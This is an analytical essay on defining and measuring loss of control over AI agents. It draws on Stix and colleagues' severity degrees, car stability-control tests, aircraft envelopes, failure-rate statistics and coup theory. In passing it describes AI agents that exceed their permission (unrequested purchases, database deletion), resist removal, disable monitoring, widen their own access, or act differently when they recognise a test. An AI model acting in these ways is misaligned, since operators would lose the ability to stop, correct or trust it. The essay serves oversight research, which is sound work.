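Stix and colleagues tried to make the existing definitions easier to use by dividing loss of control into degrees, based on an event's severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set in motion. If an AI system helped release a pathogen, for example, switching the system off would not end the resulting epidemic.

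Stix and colleagues call the mildest degree "deviation". It causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Examples include the deleted database and a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees, although they think some deviations may be early warnings of worse.

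They derived the degrees from a review of 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They kept only works that contained a scenario, meaning a detailed story or argument about how an AI system could cause some outcome. The scenario also had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, from the EU Code, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Singapore Consensus. Most of the works never used the phrase "loss of control", but 40 scenarios fit at least one definition.

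Finally, the outcome had to be concrete enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate its economic cost. Only 12 scenarios remained. For six, they found a published estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other six they made their own rough calculation. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

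The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security. In that assessment, a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, which is about $1.4 billion after inflation. The upper boundary, between bounded and strict loss of control, is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues found no accepted figure for that boundary and describe theirs as illustrative.

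To plot the scenarios, they converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic because the twelve scenarios cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, and on a linear scale most of the points would be crowded together at the bottom.

The denominator is about 14.74. The logarithm of $10 million is 7, so a failure that costs $10 million scores 700 / 14.74, or about 47. The logarithm of $1.4 billion is about 9.15, so the threshold score is about 62. The $10 million failure falls below it and is a deviation. The scores can mislead because each tenfold increase in cost adds only about 6.8 points. The $10 million failure scores nearly half the maximum, but its cost is one 55-millionth of the cost at the top of the scale.

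### Problems with the method

Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. The graph's two axes therefore show the same measurement, so all twelve scenarios lie on a diagonal line.

This makes it impossible to place events that are high on one measure and low on the other. A trading program might lose billions in ten minutes before someone shuts it down. Another program might copy itself from server to server for years, with nobody able to remove it, and do little harm beyond wasting electricity. By cost, the trading program is a bounded loss of control and the self-copying program is a deviation. The International AI Safety Report's definition reverses this ranking, because someone easily regained control of the trading program and nobody can regain control of the other. One of the main disagreements between the definitions is whether recovery must be out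 of reach, and a single cost estimate can't help resolve it.

Stix and colleagues justify their choice by noting that economic estimates are standardised and easy to find, and that costs tend to rise with the severity of wars, pandemics and hurricanes and with the length of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. They add that the scenarios contain little information about how long the harm would take to stop, so persistence would have been difficult to estimate separately. They accept that severity and persistence can differ, but believe the two are nearly equivalent for these twelve scenarios. They also suggest that later researchers could measure effects on health or wellbeing. Their argument is reasonable for disasters of the same kind but much weaker across kinds, since a short war can cost far more than a long local blackout.

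Extinction is easier to quantify than most outcomes because nobody has to work out how many people it affects, so the four extinction scenarios were more likely to pass the test of concreteness. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the result, and suggest that it might be better to classify such scenarios by the event just before extinction, such as a pandemic or a war. That would change the strict category considerably, because it contains only these four scenarios. Although they make up a third of the sample, that share doesn't indicate how likely extinction is.

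At the other end of the scale, Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of low-cost scenarios that events below the threshold are not loss of control. But they had searched for works about the implications of future AI progress, and few of those would include a scenario as small as an incident involving one company's database. The scenarios also don't support a threshold of $1.4 billion in particular. The cheapest costs $30 billion and scores about 71, so any threshold below that would fit them equally well. The 2011 assessment itself used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Adjusted for inflation in the same way, that would put the boundary at about 55.

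A cost threshold also classifies the outcome, not the failure of control. Suppose a coding agent ignores an instruction and deletes a database, at a cost of $10 million. The same mistake in a system that processes payments for several banks might cost $2 billion, which scores 63. The deviation would then be a bounded loss of control, although the agent did nothing different. The degrees are therefore more useful for deciding how large a response should be than for finding out what went wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, describes the categories as approximate and sensibly recommends that lawmakers distinguish between them.

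### A checklist for a usable definition

A definition of loss of control that people can apply to a real incident needs six items. The table lists them for a fictional company that uses a coding agent.

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whose control is in question | The engineer on duty |
| System | The model alone, or everything connected to it | The agent and every process it has started |
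| Lost ability | Directing, correcting or stopping the system | Stopping it |
| Time allowed for recovery | How long the operator has before the failure counts | Five minutes after the order to stop |
| Harm | What harm has to occur, if any | None, but the company records any cost |
| Who judges | Who decides, and from what evidence | A safety officer from another team, using the activity logs |

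Together, these give a definition that someone can check. The company has lost control if the engineer on duty orders the agent to stop and any process the agent started is still running five minutes later. A full definition would need similar criteria for directing and correcting the agent.

None of the five definitions sets a time limit, although the right limit varies widely. A driver in a skid has a second or two, while a government may be able to give a brigade a day to return to barracks. The limit also has to suit the kind of loss. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be so gradual that nobody can say when it happened. Five minutes is a sensible limit for an agent that won't stop, but not for a company whose staff are slowly losing the ability to work without one.

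Whether a definition should require harm depends partly on what one thinks loss of control is. Most writers treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, but Barrett and colleagues also report the view that it is a harm in itself, because it is psychologically damaging whatever happens next. A more practical reason to leave harm out of an engineering definition is that a company can learn as much from an agent that ignores an order to stop but does no damage as from one that does damage. A legislature may still want to require harm in a reporting law, because otherwise regulators could receive thousands of trivial reports.

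Someone other than the operator should judge whether control has been lost, because the operator may not want to admit it. Governments have not settled who should do this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The paper finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible so far, but supports continued monitoring of the abilities that could lead to them. A public body can do this monitoring only if it is given the task and can see the evidence, much of which, such as the coding agent's logs, belongs to the company whose control is in question.

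## What vehicle crashes teach about specifying a control failure

For cars, "loss of control" was once as vague a term as it still is for AI. Anyone who had been in a skid knew what it meant, but it didn't specify a speed, angle or time that an engineer could measure. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, turned part of the term's meaning into a test that a car passes or fails.

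### The physics of a skid

In everyday driving, a car turns in proportion to the steering and with very little delay. The average driver has no experience of anything else, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the rule that required electronic stability control on new cars and light trucks. On dry pavement, the turn stops being proportional when sideways acceleration reaches about half that of gravity, and the car may then respond late and turns more or less than the driver expects.

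If the rear tyres lose grip first, the back of the car swings out and the car spins, which engineers call oversteer. If the front tyres lose grip first, the car ploughs straight on, like the car in the wet bend, which they call understeer. The yaw rate, or how fast the car is rotating, is too high for the bend in a spin and too low in understeer.

What counts as too high or too low follows from simple mechanics. A car that holds a circle of radius r at speed v has a sideways acceleration a = v²/r, so:

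yaw rate = v / r = a / v

NHTSA gives the example of a car following a large circle painted on a parking lot. If the car takes ten seconds to go halfway round, its heading changes by 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second. Doubling the speed doubles the yaw rate but quadruples the sideways acceleration. If the first speed is 10 metres per second (about 22 mph), the sideways acceleration is 0.32 g, which tyres on a dry road can easily supply. At twice that speed, about 45 mph, it would have to be 1.28 g, more than ordinary tyres can supply, so the car can't follow the circle however well the driver steers.

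Electronic stability control uses the same relationship. A computer measures the car's speed and sideways acceleration, works out what the yaw rate should be, and compares that with the actual yaw rate measured by a sensor. If the car is rotating too fast in a left-hand bend, the computer brakes the right front wheel, which turns the car back towards its path. If it is rotating too slowly, the computer brakes the left rear wheel. It can also cut engine power. This is a second control loop inside the driver's own, and it still works near the limit of grip, where steering has lost much of its effect. But it can't create grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still leave the road, though without spinning. The system also does nothing for a driver who has fallen asleep.

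### How the test works

The regulator still had to decide how much rotation counts as being out of control. NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) gives the full procedure. A machine steers the car, because human drivers would not repeat the movement exactly. Testers first drive at 50 mph on a dry surface while the machine slowly turns the wheel, and they note the angle that produces a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g. This angle, called A, is the unit for the rest of the test. Fixed angles would treat vehicles unequally, because a large vehicle usually needs its wheel turned further than a small one for the same effect.

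The car then coasts at 50 mph while the machine swings the wheel one way and then the other, holds it there for half a second, and returns it to straight ahead. The movement takes just under two seconds and resembles a driver swerving round an obstacle and back. The wheel turns by 1.5A in the first run and by 0.5A more in each later run. The final run uses 6.5A or 270 degrees, whichever is greater, up to a limit of 300 degrees. The testers do one series starting to the left and another starting to the right. A car whose A is 30 degrees gets sixteen runs in each direction, from 45 degrees to 270. NHTSA says the manoeuvre makes most vehicles spin if they don't have stability control.

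The car has to meet three limits.

| Time | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 seconds after steering begins | Sideways movement from the original path | At least 1.83 metres, or 1.52 metres for vehicles rated above 3,500 kg |
| 1 second after steering ends | Yaw rate | No more than 35% of its peak |
| 1.75 seconds after steering ends | Yaw rate | No more than 20% of its peak |

The peak is the first one after the steering reverses. If the car's rotation peaks at 40 degrees per second, it must have slowed to at most 14 one second after the wheel is straight, and to at most 8 three-quarters of a second later. A car that keeps rotating after the driver straightens the wheel is out of control because the steering no longer determines where it points.

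NHTSA also requires sideways movement because a car that hardly responded to the steering would have very little rotation to lose, so it would easily pass both yaw limits but hit the obstacle. The car must move about half a lane's width by the time the half-second pause begins. This requirement applies only to runs at 5A or more, where the driver is trying to make a large movement.

NHTSA had no practical, repeatable test for severe understeer, and expected that research on one would take several more years. It rejected delaying the rule or leaving understeer out until a test existed, on safety grounds, and specified equipment instead. A car must have a system that can brake each wheel separately, measure yaw rate, monitor the driver's steering and limit both understeer and oversteer, and the manufacturer must explain the system's logic to NHTSA on request. NHTSA also required equipment because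 it thought it almost impossible to devise a single performance test that only cars with stability control could pass.

The standard also covers failure of the safety device. After a tester disconnects a component and drives off, a warning light must come on within two minutes of the car reaching about 30 mph. Drivers may switch the system off, for example to get out of sand, but it must be on again the next time they start the car, with a few exceptions for four-wheel drive.

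The method has lasted. Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025), the Canadian counterpart, still includes the same steering test.

### The effect on crashes

NHTSA had two kinds of evidence before it made the rule. In one experiment, 120 ordinary drivers faced emergencies in a simulator at the University of Iowa: a car backing out of a driveway, a bend that tightened unexpectedly, and a gust of wind. They lost control in 50 of 179 runs without stability control and in 6 of 179 runs with it, a reduction of 88%.

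The other evidence came from real crashes. Manufacturers had been fitting the system to some luxury cars since 1997, so researchers could compare the same models before and after. To allow for how much people drove each version, they used crashes that the system was unlikely to affect as a comparison. In an early study, older cars without the system had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 crashes with other vehicles. Newer versions with the system had 699 and 14,090. Single-vehicle crashes therefore fell from 7.6 to 5.0 per hundred crashes with other vehicles, a reduction of 35%. A later study with more data and a better comparison put the reduction in single-vehicle crashes at 34% for cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles. For single-vehicle rollovers, the reductions were 71% and 84%.

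The effect looks much smaller across all crashes. In its fuller 2007 evaluation, NHTSA found that the system reduced all police-reported crash involvements by only 8% for cars and 10% for light trucks and vans, since most crashes don't begin with a skid. In 2011, NHTSA estimated that it cut fatal crashes that began with a rollover by 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks and vans. The benefit is therefore easiest to see in outcomes close to the failure that the device prevents. Similarly, a company that measured an agent's stop mechanism by the change in all customer complaints would probably see almost no effect.

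The most recent evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), uses national crash data from 2013 to 2015. It found that stability control reduced the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover by 47.7%, after allowing for speed and type of vehicle. Webb cautions that this figure measures the effect of stability control in general, not of the standard, because the data don't show whether a particular car's system met or exceeded the required level. So nobody has shown from these crashes that 35% is a better limit than 30% or 40%. The limits are reasonable, but the evidence supports them less strongly than it supports stability control itself.

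This history also supports part of Hanson's case for waiting. NHTSA wrote its test after manufacturers had built the device and about ten years of crash data had shown that it worked. NHTSA estimated that the device would eventually save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year, but credited only 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the rule, because manufacturers already planned to fit the device to 71% of new light vehicles by 2011. However, NHTSA did not wait for a complete test.

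### Five envelopes for an aircraft

Aircraft can get out of control in many more ways than cars, so a single manoeuvre would not be enough to specify the failure. Pilots usually report a loss of control when the aircraft doesn't respond as they expect, so whether they report one depends partly on their experience. In 2004 Wilborn and Foster proposed a definition based on flight data instead. *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, by Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues, describes how it works.

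The definition uses envelopes. In general, an envelope is the measured range of conditions within which a system can still be steered back to safety. Wilborn and Foster approximated it with five charts, each of which plots two quantities against each other and marks the limits of normal flight:

| Envelope | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | The angle at which the wing meets the air, and how far the aircraft is slipping sideways |
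| Unusual attitude | How far the aircraft is banked, and how far its nose is up or down |
| Structural integrity | The load on the aircraft, and its airspeed |
| Dynamic pitch control | Where the nose is heading, and how hard the pilot is moving it up or down |
| Dynamic roll control | Where the bank is heading, and how hard the pilot is rolling the aircraft |

The last two project the aircraft's motion one second ahead. *Loss of Control in Flight*, by Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield, gives the formula for pitch as the present angle plus the change expected over the next second. An aircraft whose nose is 20 degrees up and rising at 10 degrees per second counts as 30 degrees up. Comparing this angle with the pilot's commands shows whether the aircraft is moving with the controls or against them.

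Wilborn and Foster plotted 24 incidents and accidents on the charts. They found that normal manoeuvres, even aggressive ones, rarely exceed more than one envelope. They classed a flight that exceeds two as borderline and one that exceeds three or more as a loss of control. Requiring a flight to exceed several at once reduces false alarms, because a pilot may exceed one by banking steeply on purpose.

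Combining charts also helps to catch failures that one chart would miss. Kwatny and colleagues simulated a small-scale model of an airliner in a steady turn with its controls fixed. At 90 feet per second, it settled into the turn. At 87, it was swinging violently within 20 seconds, yet the flight still looked well contained on the chart of adverse aerodynamics. At 85, roughly its stalling speed, it fell steeply and erratically. A long record of steady flight at 90 would therefore have been a poor guide to flight at 85, even though the speeds differ by less than 6%.

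The charts have other shortcomings. Kwatny and colleagues point out that investigators can use them to establish when control was lost and which variables were involved, but not to explain why it happened or to find a weakness in a design beforehand. An aircraft can also be inside every limit and already bound to leave them, whatever the pilot does, like a car that is still in its lane but going too fast for the next bend. Kwatny and colleagues use the term "safe set" for the conditions from which some use of the controls can keep the aircraft within its limits. They say that, strictly speaking, control is lost when the aircraft leaves the safe set, though it may still be possible to recover.

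Pilots' ratings don't always match the charts either. Macedo and colleagues put six pilots through four simulated emergencies, including engine failure and ice on the aircraft. They compared the number of envelopes exceeded with the pilots' ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, a ten-point scale on which 10 means that control was lost. The two measures were only weakly to moderately correlated, and they matched poorly on which events threatened control. A pilot who works extremely hard can keep a bad aircraft within normal limits. The rating records that effort, while most of the charts record only the result, so the mismatch is not necessarily a fault in the charts. Similarly, an AI agent's logs could look normal because an engineer spends all day correcting the agent.

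### How much a clean record proves

A definition makes it possible to count failures, but a count means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or flights made. Bromfield and Landry report in *Loss of Control In Flight* that commercial jets had 11 fatal accidents per million departures in 1960 and fewer than 0.3 in 2015. A count of accidents alone would have hidden much of this improvement, because airlines now fly far more often. Loss of control remained the leading category of fatal accident throughout, so the overall rate can fall while the leading cause stays the same.

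Rare failures raise a further problem, because a system may have had none so far. Suppose that each of n trials fails with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%.

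Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to do this, and it would show only that they were no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

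The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent. Suppose a company gives its coding agent 3,000 tasks and the agent never deletes anything without permission. The upper bound on the rate of unauthorized deletions is then 3 in 3,000, or one per thousand tasks. If customers give the agent 50,000 tasks a day, that record is consistent with as many as 50 such deletions a day. To rule out more than one a day, the company would need 150,000 runs without a failure. One failure among them would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

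These figures depend on assumptions that are easier to satisfy on a road than in a software company. The runs have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs are really 30 tasks repeated a hundred times each, and a given task either always causes the failure or never does, the company has only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. The tasks also have to resemble those that customers will set, in the same proportions. If customers give the agent access to systems the testers left out, the test doesn't measure how the agent behaves on those systems.

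The bound also depends on someone noticing the failures. If the company's monitoring catches only half of the deletions, the bound doubles to 6/n. The agent also has to stay the same, so strictly, an update restarts the count unless the company has good reason to think that the new version fails no more often than the old one. A car maker can argue from the design that new upholstery doesn't affect the brakes, but it is much harder to argue that further training hasn't changed a particular behavior of a model.

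The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per task or per action. An agent that takes 400 actions per task has more chances to go wrong than one that takes four, so a rate per task would make longer tasks look more dangerous, while a rate per action might make them look safer. Publishing both rates takes little extra work.

### What automated driving added

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven themselves 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. That was far too few miles to compare their rates of injury or death with those of human drivers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. It also reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

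That distance is more than enough to compare injuries but gives little evidence about deaths. At the national average in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and about a quarter of the time they would have none. So even if the driverless cars had had no deaths over that distance, it would not have been strong evidence that they were less prone to fatal crashes. Someone would also have to decide in advance whether to count a death against the driverless car if a speeding driver hits it while it is stopped at a red light.

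Engineers have learned a lot from two individual crashes, because crash rates don't show what went wrong. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her movement history with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

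A human operator was supposed to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In terms of the control loop, the car sensed the danger but failed at deciding, and the operator who was meant to compensate for such failures was no longer sensing. A company that relies on an employee to approve an AI agent's actions all day runs the same risk that the employee will stop paying attention.

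The Cruise collision in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how much the description of a control failure depends on where an investigation stops. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the software mistook the impact for a side collision, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a collision of that kind. Cruise changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay in place after such a crash.

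Anyone who looked only at the first impact would have blamed the human driver and perhaps learned nothing about the Cruise car. The dragging was the most useful part of the evidence, but Cruise had a reason to omit it. The company's first reports to NHTSA left it out, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

### Automation that fought its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case, because its software repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the Lion Air pilots used the trim switches to raise it, MCAS pushed it down again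 a few seconds later. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea. The two crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS followed the same rule each time, regardless of why the pilots were raising the nose, though to them it may well have felt like a struggle with an opponent. Unlike a defecting commander, MCAS had no other method to try. When the Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the motor it used, it could do nothing until they switched the power back on.

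The 737 MAX crashes show that seeing a system act against a correction isn't enough to identify defection. An observer has to vary the correction and see whether the resistance changes to defeat it. By that test the crashes were accidents, though of an especially dangerous kind, and engineers could remove the fault by changing the rule that MCAS, the flight-control software, followed. The revised version compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

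The crashes also exposed a gap in testing. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without the failed sensor that would cause such a command and set off other alarms. The pilots in the two crashes had to deal with those alarms and the MCAS command at once. Macedo and colleagues draw the broader lesson that a system meant to prevent the first stages of a loss of control, such as a stall, can end up causing the accident.

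### What carries over to AI agents

The design of the stability test transfers well to AI agents. An engineer can disturb an agent in a standard way, wait for a set time and measure how much activity remains. For the company with the coding agent, the disturbance could be an order to stop, given halfway through a large job. The limits could be that no more than a fifth of the agent's processes are still running after one minute, and none after five. The test would have the same loophole, because an agent that refuses every job will pass any test of stopping. The company therefore needs an equivalent of the sideways-movement requirement, such as a minimum share of ordinary jobs that the agent must complete in the same series of tests.

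The company could also set envelopes for how many files the agent changes, how much it spends, how many new permissions it requests and how often it repeats a command that a person has cancelled. One figure outside its envelope might only mean an unusual job, but three at once would be a reason to look closer. Setting the limits requires records of real failures. Wilborn and Foster had flight data from 24 of them, and NHTSA had police reports from seven states. Those reports exist partly because somebody has to pay for the damage, and manufacturers did not control them the way AI companies control their agents' logs.

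The greatest difference is that engineers know the physics of a car. They can use its speed, its tyres and the radius of a bend to predict roughly where it will start to slide, so a few runs at 50 mph on a dry surface help them estimate how it will behave at other speeds and on other roads. Kwatny and colleagues could likewise calculate where their model aircraft would stall. Engineers have no comparable theory for predicting which tasks lie close to the edge of an AI agent's envelope, or whether two tasks that look alike to a person are alike for the agent, so they can apply a test result with confidence only to tasks like those in the test.

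An agent's tasks are also far more varied than a driver's. A coding agent may receive any instruction a customer can write, in any combination of software. NHTSA doubted that tests alone could cover even understeer, because they might have to include so many conditions. Where it could not test the result, it required certain equipment instead. That approach is therefore likely to matter more for AI than for cars.

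Finally, a car doesn't normally behave differently because someone is testing it. In one exception, Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test, but engineers had programmed them to do so and other engineers could find the code. Some AI models can recognise a test without being programmed to. If such a model completes 3,000 test runs without failing, the company can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate in tests, but would have to count runs from ordinary use to learn how often it fails there.

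## What coups teach about agents that stop obeying

Unlike a car, an army officer can wait for a good moment to rebel. He may obey every order for twenty years and then join a coup when it looks likely to succeed. Political scientists have spent decades counting coups and explaining why some succeed and others fail. Their work is the closest equivalent to crash data for defection, which is when an agent works against its principal.

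### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. Some Nepalese police rose against their officers over bad food, but this was a mutiny because nobody challenged the prime minister. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, which doesn't count as a coup because the army was foreign. A Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008, which doesn't count because it was legal. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. Under this definition, the brigade that stays in the capital against orders is defecting, but it isn't attempting a coup until it tries to remove the chief executive.

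Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer this test to asking whether the plotters got what they wanted, because nobody can verify what plotters want. The definitions of AI loss of control have no comparable time limit.

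Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 possible coups from 14 earlier datasets. After checking them and adding a few new cases, they had 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The version of their data that runs to 2023 has 491 attempts and 245 successes. These totals will change, because on 29 August 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow within weeks. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition and starts in 1945, lists 472 completed coups and 408 failed attempts. Its total is almost 80% higher, but its success rate is also close to half.

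### Why officers join

The political scientist Naunihal Singh regards a coup as a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. In his 2014 book on military coups, he rejected two older theories, one that treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and one that treats it as an election, which the more popular side wins. Singh interviewed many officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. Most told him that their politics had little to do with which side they chose, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). They wanted to be on the winning side and didn't want to get their soldiers killed for a lost cause.

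Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, put a similar idea into a formula. Suppose that an officer gains B if he joins a coup that succeeds, and loses C if he joins one that fails. Staying out brings him nothing either way. If he believes that the chance of success is p, he joins when:

pB − (1 − p)C > 0

p > C / (B + C)

If someone would gain 4 from joining a successful coup and lose 6 from joining a failed one, they join when they think the chance of success is above 60%. If failure means execution and they would lose 36, they need to think the chance is above 90%.

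Staying out is usually risky too, however, because the winners of a coup often purge officers who didn't help them. Suppose an officer would lose 5 if he stayed loyal and the government fell. The threshold for joining then drops to C / (B + C + 5), which is 6/15, or 40%. An officer who thinks the coup has a 50% chance of success would have stayed out before but now joins, even though he doesn't like the plotters any better.

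Because a coup's chance of success depends on what other officers do, it can succeed or fail in the same army, with the same weapons, grievances and loyalties. For example, every officer might join only if they think the chance of success is at least 60%. If they all think it is 30%, nobody joins and the coup fails, but if they all think it is 70%, everybody joins and it succeeds.

This is why plotters so often head for the broadcaster. Suppose officers initially give a coup a 30% chance of success, and plotters capture the main radio station in 80% of coups that succeed and 20% of coups that fail. Out of 100 such coups, the plotters would capture the station in 38 and win 24 of those. They would win 6 of the other 62. An officer who hears the plotters on the radio should therefore put their chances at 24 in 38, or 63%, just over his threshold. If he hears the government instead, he should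 put their chances at 6 in 62, or about 10%.

The arithmetic understates the effect, because each officer also knows that the others are listening. If he expects the broadcast to persuade them, the chance of success rises again. Singh's advice on what to broadcast follows from this. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he describes a broadcast that announces "we have already succeeded". According to Orbach, Singh thinks plotters waste their airtime by explaining why their cause is just.

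Baker and colleagues also show how uncertainty can determine which of the two outcomes occurs. In their model, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least as large as the government's strength, which each person can observe only roughly. When those observations are nearly exact, the coup succeeds if the government's strength is below B / (B + C), where B is the gain and C is the cost, and otherwise nobody joins. With a gain of 4 and a cost of 6, that limit is 40%. If an oil discovery, for example, doubles the gain to 8, the limit rises to 57%. A government that would fall if 45% of its officers joined a coup would therefore be safe before the discovery but not after it.

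### Objections to the coordination theory

Singh's critics point to plotters who captured a broadcaster and still lost. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes. But they didn't capture President Erdoğan, who addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded their tanks. Orbach concludes that capturing one station is no longer enough where people have many channels and social media. The plotters in Niger still attacked the national television station in August 2026, along with the presidential palace and an airbase, according to Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026).

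Orbach also thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. In Germany on 20 July 1944, many officers at first believed the conspirators' claim that the whole army had joined them. The coup collapsed once it became clear that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed soldiers would not follow anyone against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, the senior generals seemed divided over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered them to crush it.

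In both cases, one piece of news changed what every officer expected of the others, as Singh's theory would predict. But the news had this effect only because of what officers already believed about Hitler and the emperor. Even if officers don't act on their own ideology, they have to consider what other officers believe. A theory of coordination among AI systems would likewise have to include what those systems have in common.

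### Why a quiet army proves little

Coup attempts are rare. The 491 attempts up to 2023 occurred over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years. Yet about half of them succeeded, a high rate for a crime that can carry the death penalty. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk. The success rate therefore reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. This would explain why attempts have become less frequent while the success rate has stayed fairly stable, a pattern Baker and colleagues also observe.

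If Capozza is right, ten years without a coup attempt may mean that the officers are loyal, or that they have not yet had a good chance. The same ambiguity undermines a failure rate calculated from a clean record, because the upper bound of 3/n assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing. If a coding agent completes 3,000 tasks and none of them gives it an opportunity to disable its monitoring, the record contains no trials of the failure that worries the company most. To learn anything about defection, the company has to include tasks in which defection would appear to work.

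Capozza adds that plotters draw influence from command and closeness to the ruler as well as from weapons, and that those with the least firepower succeed most often. For an AI agent, the equivalent of closeness is access, so an agent with modest abilities that can change its own permissions may deserve more attention than a more capable one that can't.

### Prevention and its price

The political scientist Peter Feaver analyses armies with the same principal-agent theory that economists apply to employees. Civilian leaders decide how closely to monitor their officers, and the officers decide whether to obey based on how likely they think they are to be caught and punished. If an officer would gain 10 by ignoring an order and lose 40 if caught, he obeys when he thinks the chance of being caught is above 25%.

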